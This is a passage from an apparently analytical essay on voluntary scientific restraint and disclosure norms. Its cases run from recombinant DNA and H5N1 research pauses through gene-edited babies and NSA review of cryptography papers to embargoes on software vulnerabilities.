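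Ullrich then repeated the work with a vector that NIH certified in April. His laboratory heads announced the success in May without mentioning the first attempt. The public learned of that attempt only on 30 September, when *Science* reported it, about seven months after the cloning. The Senate held hearings, and the university and NIH investigated and took "no further action". In the 1990s a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on the findings of those investigations.

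The lenient response was partly justified, because the forbidden vector turned out to be safer than the permitted one. Leniency also fits Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions. The breach caused a scandal, but other laboratories did not conclude that the rules were now pointless. Unlike the publication of a secret, one laboratory's shortcut did not make other laboratories' precautions less useful.

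NIH treated a deliberate breach more severely. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy, violating the guidelines and the rules that protect human subjects. He resigned as head of his department. Although he had done the work abroad, he also lost several grants and, for three years, had to attach the report on his misconduct to any request for NIH money.

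### Why officials could not keep the flu details secret

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference that his team had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained similar results. The US government had funded both studies, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, an analysis of the dispute.

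Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. On 20 December the US government asked both journals to print the main conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The government was following the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, a later review, notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results in this way after researchers had submitted them.

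The board had no legal power over the journals. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), the journals and the authors would accept the cuts only if scientists with a legitimate need could still get the details. Breit had arranged something similar for fission papers, but only among one country's physicists in wartime. The flu results mattered to public health officials in many countries, including Indonesia and Vietnam, which had supplied virus samples. If all of those officials had received the details, the details would probably have leaked.

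In March 2012 the board reversed itself. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that the members voted unanimously for full publication of a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of the other. Both papers appeared that year.

This attempt failed when the board withdrew its request, not because anyone held out or defected. The authors and journals had been willing to make cuts on one condition. Even if the board had not withdrawn its request, the details would have been hard to keep secret. Fouchier had already announced what was possible, and two teams had reached similar results, so a third could probably have done so too. Officials would have had to protect the details indefinitely, for as long as anyone could misuse them.

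### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still unpublished, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on research likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and on experiments with the live viruses that already did so in ferrets. They could still publish finished work. Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw* points out that most other flu research continued.

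The 60-day pause was due to end on 20 March. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending it until national authorities had settled the safety conditions for such work, and the researchers agreed. In October three of the leading signatories, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had met the conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for all the others. On 23 January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one new one declared an end to the pause, which had lasted about six times as long as planned.

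Epstein's history mentions no laboratory that refused to join. The final letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), had 40 signatories with 32 affiliations, so the group probably included much of the small field that could do this work. It is unclear whether laboratories outside the group also paused this work.

A later paper looked like a possible breach of the pause. In May 2013 a team at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China reported that it had made hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus that spread between guinea pigs. Its senior author, Hualan Chen, had signed the letter ending the pause. According to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an American infectious disease centre, the team said that it had finished its experiments before the pause began and that, because of the pause, it had not tested the viruses in ferrets.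 Outsiders could do little to check those dates. But the team had to explain its timing as soon as it published, and the prospect of having to do so makes a secret breach unattractive.

Some critics doubted that the pause was significant. The signatories said they wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and to let governments review their policies, so they always expected to resume. Richard Roberts, a Nobel Prize-winning molecular biologist, said in WGBH's *Bird flu researchers to meet about research moratorium* (2012) that the pause should last until there had been a comprehensive debate, not just one among "insiders who have a vested interest". One signatory, the Italian flu researcher Ilaria Capua, publicly asked whether such experiments should continue at all, though she too signed the letter that ended the pause.

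### The US government takes over

The signatories made an exception for laboratories in the United States and US-funded laboratories abroad, which were to wait until the US government had settled its rules. NIH issued them four weeks later, on 21 February 2013. They required the Department of Health and Human Services to review certain H5N1 proposals before funding them. One condition for funding was that the virus could also arise naturally, because experimenting with a virus that would never occur in nature would create a danger without helping to prepare for one.

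In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of accidents, including the shipment of live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead. In response, on 17 October the government stopped funding "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The term "gain-of-function" covers any work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

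This funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review process. Fouchier and Kawaoka had joined the group Scientists for Science, which argued that such work was essential and could be done safely. The government had relied on their consent in 2012, but in 2014 it could withhold the money.

A funder can stop only the work that it pays for and recognises as dangerous. NIH decided that a project it supported at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause, but told the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Politicians later fought over that decision. (NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have produced it.)

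The review process that replaced the pause examined only four proposals in seven years. Yet in one survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create the pathogens the process covered. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most such research escaped review.

The government issued a broader policy in May 2024, again only for federally funded research. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials replaced the 2024 policy, which he gave them 120 days to do. The order also called for a strategy to govern privately funded work, but Epstein notes that binding rules for such work would need new legislation or new regulations under existing law.

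### Leaders, funders or a short wait

The two voluntary pauses may have held because the leaders of each field restrained themselves and funders supported them. The evidence for the leaders' part is good. In both 1974 and 2012, the people who proposed the pause included the scientists whose experiments had caused alarm, so other researchers who complied did not fall further behind them.

The funders' role is less clear. NIH had no rules on recombinant DNA during the seven months before Asilomar, although it was the meeting's main sponsor and most American researchers in the field depended on it for funding. The American government had more direct influence in 2012, because it had paid for both disputed studies and was drafting rules for future grants. But in both cases, the funder's power to refuse money mattered mainly after the voluntary pause had ended.

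The other explanation is that the pauses were short. Cook-Deegan compares the 1974 pause to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, and doubts that the drivers would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines. The dates support him. Watson wanted to resume after seven months, and Fouchier and Kawaoka after less than nine. The flu researchers accepted a much longer pause than they had announced, but each extension came with conditions they expected governments to meet soon.

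Restraint can last much longer when a funder imposes it. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years even though leading researchers objected. For most of the 23 years before Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997, the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation and the riskier kinds of fetal research. Federally funded scientists seem to have complied, although many thought the policy unwise. But private clinics continued the work with patients' fees, and the government lost its most direct means of influencing them.

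Researchers therefore probably volunteered because the wait was short and leaders in the field had set an example, while the restraint lasted after the volunteers wanted to resume because of the funders. Neither pause shows what would have happened if a leading laboratory had refused. One refusal would not have made restraint useless, but the other researchers might have lost patience much sooner if they had to watch a rival collect results they could have had first.

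### Mirror bacteria

A more recent appeal, published in *Science* in December 2024, has no end date. In it, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things use mostly one form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and the viruses that normally attack bacteria. The scientists asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

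As in 1974, those who made the appeal included researchers who had worked towards what they now opposed, and they asked scientists to give up only some of their work. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, could continue. They also acted earlier than Berg, who was trying to stop experiments that other scientists were already planning. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Researchers give up little by holding back while nobody can build one. The incentive to ignore the appeal will grow as the technology improves, and unlike the scientists of 1974, researchers have no meeting a few months away at which they can expect permission to resume.

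## Gene-edited babies in 2018: a norm that outlasted the scientist who broke it

The norm against starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo has no end date, like the appeal over mirror bacteria. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke it in 2018, and nobody else has announced the birth of a gene-edited baby since.

### What the 2015 summit asked for

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. It became cheap and fairly easy after 2012, when biologists turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into an editing tool. If doctors edit a patient's blood or liver cells, the patient's children should not inherit the changes. Editing an embryo, known as germline or heritable editing, can change every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the changes.

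In December 2015 two American national academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The twelve-member organising committee concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with germline editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratories could continue editing embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

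The committee included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, and two scientists from the Chinese academy. Another member was Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had published the first paper on CRISPR as an editing tool. But the members spoke only for themselves and could not bind anyone. They acknowledged that each nation had authority to regulate what happened within its borders.

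China's rules were vague. Ministerial guidelines prohibited embryo research that "violates ethical or moral principles", according to AP's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). Scientific advice also became less clear in 2017, when another committee of the US academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague".

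### About sixty people who knew or suspected

In January 2017 He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, spoke at a small meeting in Berkeley, California, that Doudna had helped organise. He said that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital for ethics approval to do it. Because he had publicly endorsed the norm, he was a defector rather than a holdout.

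Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019) describes how He Jiankui recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. The fathers were not a danger to their children, because clinics can wash the virus out of sperm. He wanted to protect the children from infection later in life. Twin girls were born in October 2018, and by his own account only one of them had the edit in both copies of the gene. A third child was born from another pregnancy.

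About five dozen people outside the study knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, according to Ryan Ferrell, who handled his public relations. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, objected that the work put a child's health at risk and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Stephen Quake of Stanford, He Jiankui's former adviser, says he discouraged the plan and then urged him to follow proper ethical procedures. When Quake heard of the pregnancy, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, criticised He Jiankui angrily for at least half an hour in early 2018 and assumed this had dissuaded him. By then, He Jiankui had already tried and failed to start one pregnancy.

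Porteus later told AP that he "could have raised a hue and cry". It is not clear where he could have reported the plans, since no international body enforces rules on bioethics. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) argued for creating such a place in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*. The first news report came 17 months after the first meeting with couples. Many scientists knew much sooner, and the delay came mostly from their not telling anyone who could intervene.

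*Nature* requires authors to register clinical trials before they submit a paper, so on 8 November He Jiankui posted a description of his trial in a Chinese registry. A reporter found it, and MIT Technology Review published the story on 25 November, two days before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. He Jiankui had planned to wait for a journal to publish his paper before announcing the births, but he then announced them at once.

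### Punishment after the breach

More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling the experiment "crazy". *Nature* cancelled its review of the paper the day after the story broke. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), the medical journal *JAMA* then sent it to 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the reviewers, said *JAMA* rejected it in January 2019.

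He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine, which the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, puts at three million yuan. China also tightened its rules on embryo research, and since 2021 its criminal law has prohibited implanting edited embryos.

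The World Health Organization formed a committee of 18 experts to develop global standards. In 2019 experts proposed that the organization register all gene-editing experiments and that journals refuse papers about unregistered ones. A registry had already exposed one breach, but a scientist who did not want to publish would have little reason to register.

The institutions dealt much less openly with the people who had known. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut without publishing details of its review. Chinese investigators accused He Jiankui of forging documents but released no proof. Other scientists could see that starting such a pregnancy might ruin a career, but they learned little about what to do if a colleague confided a similar plan.

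### Would a formal moratorium have helped?

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit declined to call for a ban. They thought trials were still too risky, but *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records that they also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards such trials.

In March 2019, Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing until countries had agreed on a framework for governing it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019), they suggested that five years "might be appropriate" and hoped that countries would join voluntarily. The moratorium would have covered only heritable editing, and scientists could have continued to experiment on embryos. BioSpace's *Leading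 Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing* quotes Lander as saying that starting with the word "moratorium" brought "an important clarity".

Doudna, who had served with Lander on the 2015 committee, criticised the proposal. Other opponents, quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, argued that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted secretly and against a clear consensus. The US academies and the Royal Society instead set up an international commission to work out standards for germline editing.

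Opponents of a simple prohibition were probably right that it would not have stopped He Jiankui, who had ignored several direct warnings. But in Hong Kong he told the summit's organisers that he had "complied with all the criteria" in the 2017 report and a similar British one. The people who wrote the 2017 report reject that claim, but he could hardly have claimed to comply with a prohibition. A clear rule might also have helped the people he confided in, who Hurlbut said afterwards "weren't clear what to do". A norm with no inspectors depends on such people to report a breach.

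### Why nobody raced to follow

After Joliot refused to withhold his results in 1939, Columbia published its own within weeks, but no laboratory responded to the news from Shenzhen by starting another gene-edited pregnancy. Much of this difference comes from what each norm protected.

Suppose ten clinics could each start ten pregnancies a year with edited embryos. If one clinic does so, the other nine still spare 90 children the risk by holding back. If they were keeping a secret, which is a weakest-link good, their restraint would protect nothing once one clinic disclosed it. He Jiankui's experiment was irreversible, like disclosing a secret, and the children may pass on their edited genes. But it did not make the next edited embryo any safer, so other scientists had as much reason for restraint as before.

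He Jiankui showed much of his data in Hong Kong, where nearly two million people watched online, and other scientists worked from screenshots. A year later MIT Technology Review printed excerpts from the paper that the journals had refused. A norm of secrecy could not have survived this publicity, but it probably strengthened the norm against gene-edited babies. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist, saw signs in the data that the editing had gone wrong, and wanted the paper made public so that others would not repeat the experiment.

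A rival also had little to gain by repeating the experiment. He Jiankui had expected fame, and in his application for ethics approval he compared the project to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had won a Nobel Prize. A second scientist would have shared the condemnation without being first. Condemnation can fade, though, as it did for Robert Edwards. Critics denounced him over the first IVF birth in 1978, but he later received the Nobel Prize for that work. The first gene-edited birth that doctors accept as safe and useful could still bring great credit, but that prospect gives an ambitious scientist a reason to get the rules changed before trying.

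A breach of this norm is easier to detect than a leaked manuscript, because it requires parents, embryologists and a clinic, and produces a child. But He Jiankui was caught because he wanted credit, and a clinic that sold the service discreetly might escape notice for years. He told The New York Times (2026) in January that all three children were healthy, but outsiders have been unable to evaluate them independently.

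The prison sentence must have discouraged imitators in China, but it is hard to say how many there would have been. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked on embryo editing for six years, saw no sign before 2025 that anyone wanted to take it to the clinic. The tools were unreliable, and few families needed them. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that found fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States to couples certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. The norm may have lasted partly because most scientists did not yet want to do what it ruled out.

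### Companies that want the rule changed

By 2025 some startups wanted to create gene-edited babies. In August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, which NPR (2025) described as the first company to say publicly that it would try. Two others, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. Some of the interest went well beyond preventing disease. At a conference in Berkeley that June, Max Berry, a biotech founder, said that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby", although experts doubt that editing could do much to raise intelligence because the trait is so complex.

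In the United States, the main obstacle is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has added to spending bills every year for about a decade. It bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Manhattan Genomics lobbied to revise the passage. Other companies have looked abroad, and Preventive reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Berry thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months.

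Three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy had already called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing in May 2025. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) calls for stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials. The organisations repeated their call in November in response to the new companies. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) asks regulators, funders and journal editors to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside established ethical and legal frameworks.

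These organisations have a private interest in restraint, much as the villagers of Törbel did. The alliance alone has more than 400 members, including companies that develop treatments for patients' ordinary cells, and they fear that a scandal over embryos would damage public trust in the whole field. But the organisations have little power over privately funded startups. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has invested in Preventive, so it does not depend on the public funders who could stop a university laboratory. Patent holders may have more influence. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses two of the more precise editing methods under terms that prohibit using them to modify the human germline.

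Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which has promised to work only in the United States and to follow federal and state rules. In June a laboratory at Columbia University reported using one of the more precise methods in human embryos, though its scientists called clinical use "premature", according to Scientific American. The biologist Paul Knoepfler responded by calling for a temporary moratorium, and in August Smith and Hunt again argued for waiting at least ten years in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

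Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics now hopes to show that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh the risks. In late September, *Trends in Genetics* published an opinion article by Tie that drew heavy scrutiny. The societies' appeal to editors did not clearly cover her, since she says she will stay within the law.

So far Tie is trying to change the rule, as James Watson did at Asilomar, and no company has announced a pregnancy. But the norm would be much harder to maintain if Congress dropped its restriction. The first company to offer edited embryos could then win customers with much less risk of punishment, and its competitors would have a reason to hurry that nobody had in 2018.

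## Cryptography papers and software flaws: open-ended review against short embargoes

The norm against gene-edited babies survived a breach, but a technical result is no longer secret once someone publishes it. People who want to withhold results can still choose how much to withhold and for how long. In the early 1980s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, began asking academic cryptographers to show it their papers before publication. It could then ask them to withhold a result without setting a release date. Software firms also keep flaws secret, but usually only for the weeks or months they need to repair them.

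### A warning to the engineers

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all advanced work on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The NSA accepted that they had used no classified material, but according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), it still "regarded the technique as classified".

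In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from one of its members, Joseph Meyer, warning that publishing cryptography research might break the law on arms exports. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director, Bobby Inman, said that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

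Hellman was due to present papers with two graduate students at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. Hellman gave the students' talks while they stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action. One of the students was Ralph Merkle, whose work caused a similar dispute twelve years later.

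Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which subjects he should avoid, but its staff would not tell him. A list of dangerous subjects would have revealed something about American codes, so researchers willing to avoid those subjects could not find out what they were.

The NSA had little legal power over private cryptographers. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the government could not constitutionally use the arms export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). Inman, the NSA's director, sought a new law, but the agency's own history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". The NSA also had the Patent Office forbid George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to disclose an encryption device he had invented. The Patent Office withdrew the order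 in June 1978 after public protests.

### The scheme of 1981

Inman then asked academics for a voluntary arrangement and warned that he might otherwise return to Congress. The American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it because its members had no security clearances, so they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and because they thought researchers would cooperate more willingly with a voluntary system.

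Under a scheme proposed in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. An author who lost the appeal could still publish.

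In 1940, American journals held doubtful fission papers until Gregory Breit's subcommittee had read them. The NSA reviewed cryptography papers while the journals were reviewing them, so outside referees might already have the manuscript when the agency objected. The agency disliked this overlap.

Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge of actual code systems, and that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that Davida also thought the country had more to fear from electronic spying on poorly protected businesses.

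Davida's last argument reflects a difference from 1940, when physicists could largely agree that helping a German bomb project would be a disaster. Cryptographers disagreed about whether publication was harmful at all, because an encryption method that hides a foreign government's messages also protects a bank's. A researcher who agreed with Davida had a reason to publish even if he didn't care about credit.

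### Hundreds of papers and few objections

Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found problems with two, which it resolved with the authors. Landau puts the total by 1982 at 35, also with two objections. They may have counted at different dates, but on either count the agency objected to about one paper in twenty. By January 1988 it had received more than 500 papers and would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld work entirely at its request.

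Pierce thought the scheme had already failed by 1984. He quoted a 1982 book, which said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, and reported that the NSA was threatening to enforce restrictive laws instead. The 500 submissions by the start of 1988 make his view hard to accept. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year in the early 1980s, so even if the field had grown since then, many of them were probably taking part.

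Taking part required little of most researchers, who mailed the NSA an extra copy of a manuscript while the journal went ahead as usual. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology already sent the NSA all its cryptography results when it sent them to other experts for comment. The agency benefited even when it had no objection, because, as Landau remarks, it is easier to follow the competition "if they send you their papers". The NSA therefore had its own reason to keep monitoring, like the officials of Törbel who kept half of each fine.

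Researchers seem to have benefited from the relationship too. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the US Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli scientists who had found a way to prove one's identity without revealing secret information. They had already presented the method in Israel, Europe and the United States. American colleagues and a New York Times reporter called the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. The agency would not comment, but one of the Israelis, Adi Shamir, publicly thanked its staff for their help.

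None of this showed that the scheme could stop a really damaging paper. The NSA feared what it called a "blockbuster", a radical breakthrough that might get past the review. One publication is enough to end a secret, so the agency could read 499 papers in time and still suffer most of the harm from one that its author did not send. Reviewers can also miss a danger in a document they have read. The NSA had approved a grant application from Ronald Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems. According to the agency's history, his proposal was so general that its reviewers "did not spot the threat".

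### One paper on 8,000 computers

In 1989 Merkle was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. He had written a paper on encryption methods designed to run quickly in software, without special equipment. He gave copies to colleagues for review, and Xerox showed the paper to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a computer program.

The participants disagree about what happened next. Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish the paper, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989). An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it. Xerox's vice president for research called the decision to withhold it a business matter that had "nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure".

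John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had heard a different account. In his post *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), he wrote that one division of Xerox sold a lot of equipment to the NSA, which had threatened to take its business elsewhere. If so, the threat was more effective than an appeal to conscience, but it worked only on people who wanted the NSA's money, and Gilmore wrote that he did "not sell anything to the NSA".

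One of the reviewers had passed Gilmore a copy. On 13 July Merkle phoned him to say that Xerox would not allow publication, and that same day Gilmore posted the paper on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that reached more than 8,000 sites. He also offered printed copies for $10 each. This helped protect him, because the export rules did not apply to published material that anyone could buy. He faced no criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue.

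Gilmore wrote that Merkle wanted the work released but had not asked him to publish it. Merkle later sent the same sites a short letter saying he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. So one outsider published the work even though its author, his employer and apparently the NSA had all accepted or requested silence.

Gilmore had never promised anything, so he was not a defector. He believed that good encryption would make the public safer. His case closely fits the unilateralist's curse, in which the person most optimistic about publication decides whether it happens, though he may not have been mistaken. The paper's methods could protect private messages and help users detect viruses in downloaded programs, and nobody has publicly identified any harm from its release. But the NSA could hardly have proved such harm without revealing whose messages it could no longer read.

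### Why the review faded

The review scheme continued after Gilmore ended the secrecy of one paper. Its two-year trial was still running in 1994, according to a report by the computing society USACM (1994), which found few requests for changes and no lasting harm to research. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also describes the review as still in effect, but it cites the 1994 report and so adds little independent evidence. Inman, by contrast, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme had lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had grown so rapidly, though he had left the agency before most of the papers arrived. The two accounts could both be roughly right if nobody formally ended the review and fewer authors took part each year.

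Inman's explanation is plausible. In 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, so they would have noticed a colleague who ignored the NSA. As businesses began to use computers to move money and store records, more people entered the field, many with no connection to the original group. Cryptography also spread abroad, so withholding an American paper protected less and less. By March 1994 an American trade association had counted 152 foreign products that used the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government had itself published.

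Keeping results secret also became more harmful to everyone who needed encryption. In 1982 the NSA was designing codes it expected to use until 2030, so some results might have had to stay secret for half a century. Inman later changed his mind. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies as well as the government.

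Earlier voluntary censorship in the United States had mixed results too. In the First World War the government asked reporters to follow its rules, but publications outside the programme printed the forbidden information. A 1954 scheme to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad also largely failed. Pierce contrasts these with the Office of Censorship, set up in 1941, which gave the press a narrow list of military subjects to avoid. The press generally complied. Wartime loyalty must have helped, but so must the list. Hellman had been unable to get a list like this from the NSA.

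### A flaw in the internet's address book

Software firms have a more practical reason for secrecy. Attackers could exploit a flaw in a widely used program as soon as they learn of it, while users need time to install a repair, or patch. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds the flaw tells the affected firms privately, and everyone observes an embargo until an agreed date.

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. The flaw let an attacker plant a false address and send visitors to a fraudulent site. Kaminsky and engineers from the affected firms met in Redmond, Washington, to work out a fix. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* explains that they chose one that would hide the exact nature of the problem. Attackers often study a patch to discover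 what it repairs, so the firms also agreed to release their patches together on 8 July. More than 80 vendors joined the effort (Claburn, 2008, *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*).

The details stayed secret until the patches were out. Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for another 30 days, so that companies could install the patches. He planned to explain the flaw in full at a conference on 6 August.

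This second period of silence failed. Many researchers ignored the request (Edge, 2008, *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*), and one of them, Halvar Flake, published a guess that was close but incomplete. On 21 July the security firm Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed in advance, posted the missing details on its blog. It soon removed them, but some readers' software had already saved a copy (natron, 2008, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*). Matasano's founder, Thomas Ptacek, apologised and said the firm had prepared the post in case someone else revealed the flaw and then published it by accident (Linux Journal, *Details of DNS Glitch Slip into the Wild*).

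The leak came 13 days after the patches and 16 days before the planned talk, cutting the second period by more than half. The 13 days were still useful. In the first six days after the patches, 86% of the people who tested their systems on Kaminsky's website were vulnerable. By about 24 July, the figure was 52%, according to InfoSec News' *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details*. People who visit such a site are not typical users, and the leak probably hurried some of them into patching. Even so, judging by these figures, attackers found roughly 40% fewer vulnerable systems than they would have if the details had come out with the patches.

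### Processors and Wi-Fi

A much longer embargo covered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the way modern processors save time by starting work that may turn out to be unnecessary. An attacker could use them to read passwords and other protected data. Researchers reported the flaws to the chip makers in mid-2017, and the companies agreed to reveal them on 9 January 2018. Programmers had to repair the Linux operating system, whose code is public, and outsiders began to work out the problem from the unusual changes. After press reports, the companies revealed the flaws on 3 January.

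The embargo ended six days early, after roughly half a year of silence. Some firms had to release repairs hurriedly, but the large suppliers had already done much of the work. Georgy Flerov had noticed a similar clue in 1942, when the absence of fission papers revealed a secret project. Here the clue was the repair itself, which became more conspicuous as the deadline approached.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a Belgian researcher, found KRACK, a Wi-Fi flaw that let an attacker within range read some supposedly protected traffic. In July he told the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, who objected to delaying a finished patch. He let them release it quietly at the end of August, about seven weeks before he made the flaw public in October. He later regretted this, because anyone who studied the OpenBSD patch might have discovered how to attack users of systems that were still unpatched.

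OpenBSD's early patch was not a defection, because Vanhoef had agreed to it. He still announced that OpenBSD's developers would in future hear of flaws closer to the end of an embargo. Ostrom found mild penalties of this kind in long-lived commons. OpenBSD would still get a warning, but have less time to prepare and less opportunity to expose others.

### Why an embargo tolerates a leak

A secret is easier to keep when the embargo has an end date. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone will reveal it, the secret has an 86% chance of lasting three months but only a 5% chance of lasting five years. Discoverers also give up less under a short embargo, because they can expect full credit on a known day. Kaminsky spoke to a packed hall on 6 August even though the details were already public.

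The chance to repair a flaw matters at least as much to an embargo's survival as a fixed end date. In the earlier example of labs that share a dangerous result, a lab that stayed silent while another published lost as much on the last day as on the first. A firm that spends an embargo writing and distributing patches loses less from a leak with each week that passes. It would also prepare the patch even if it expected a leak, since its customers need one either way. A rumour that someone is about to publish is therefore less likely to make the others abandon the embargo. Under the NSA's review, by contrast, nothing the author or the agency did while a paper was secret would make it safe to publish later.

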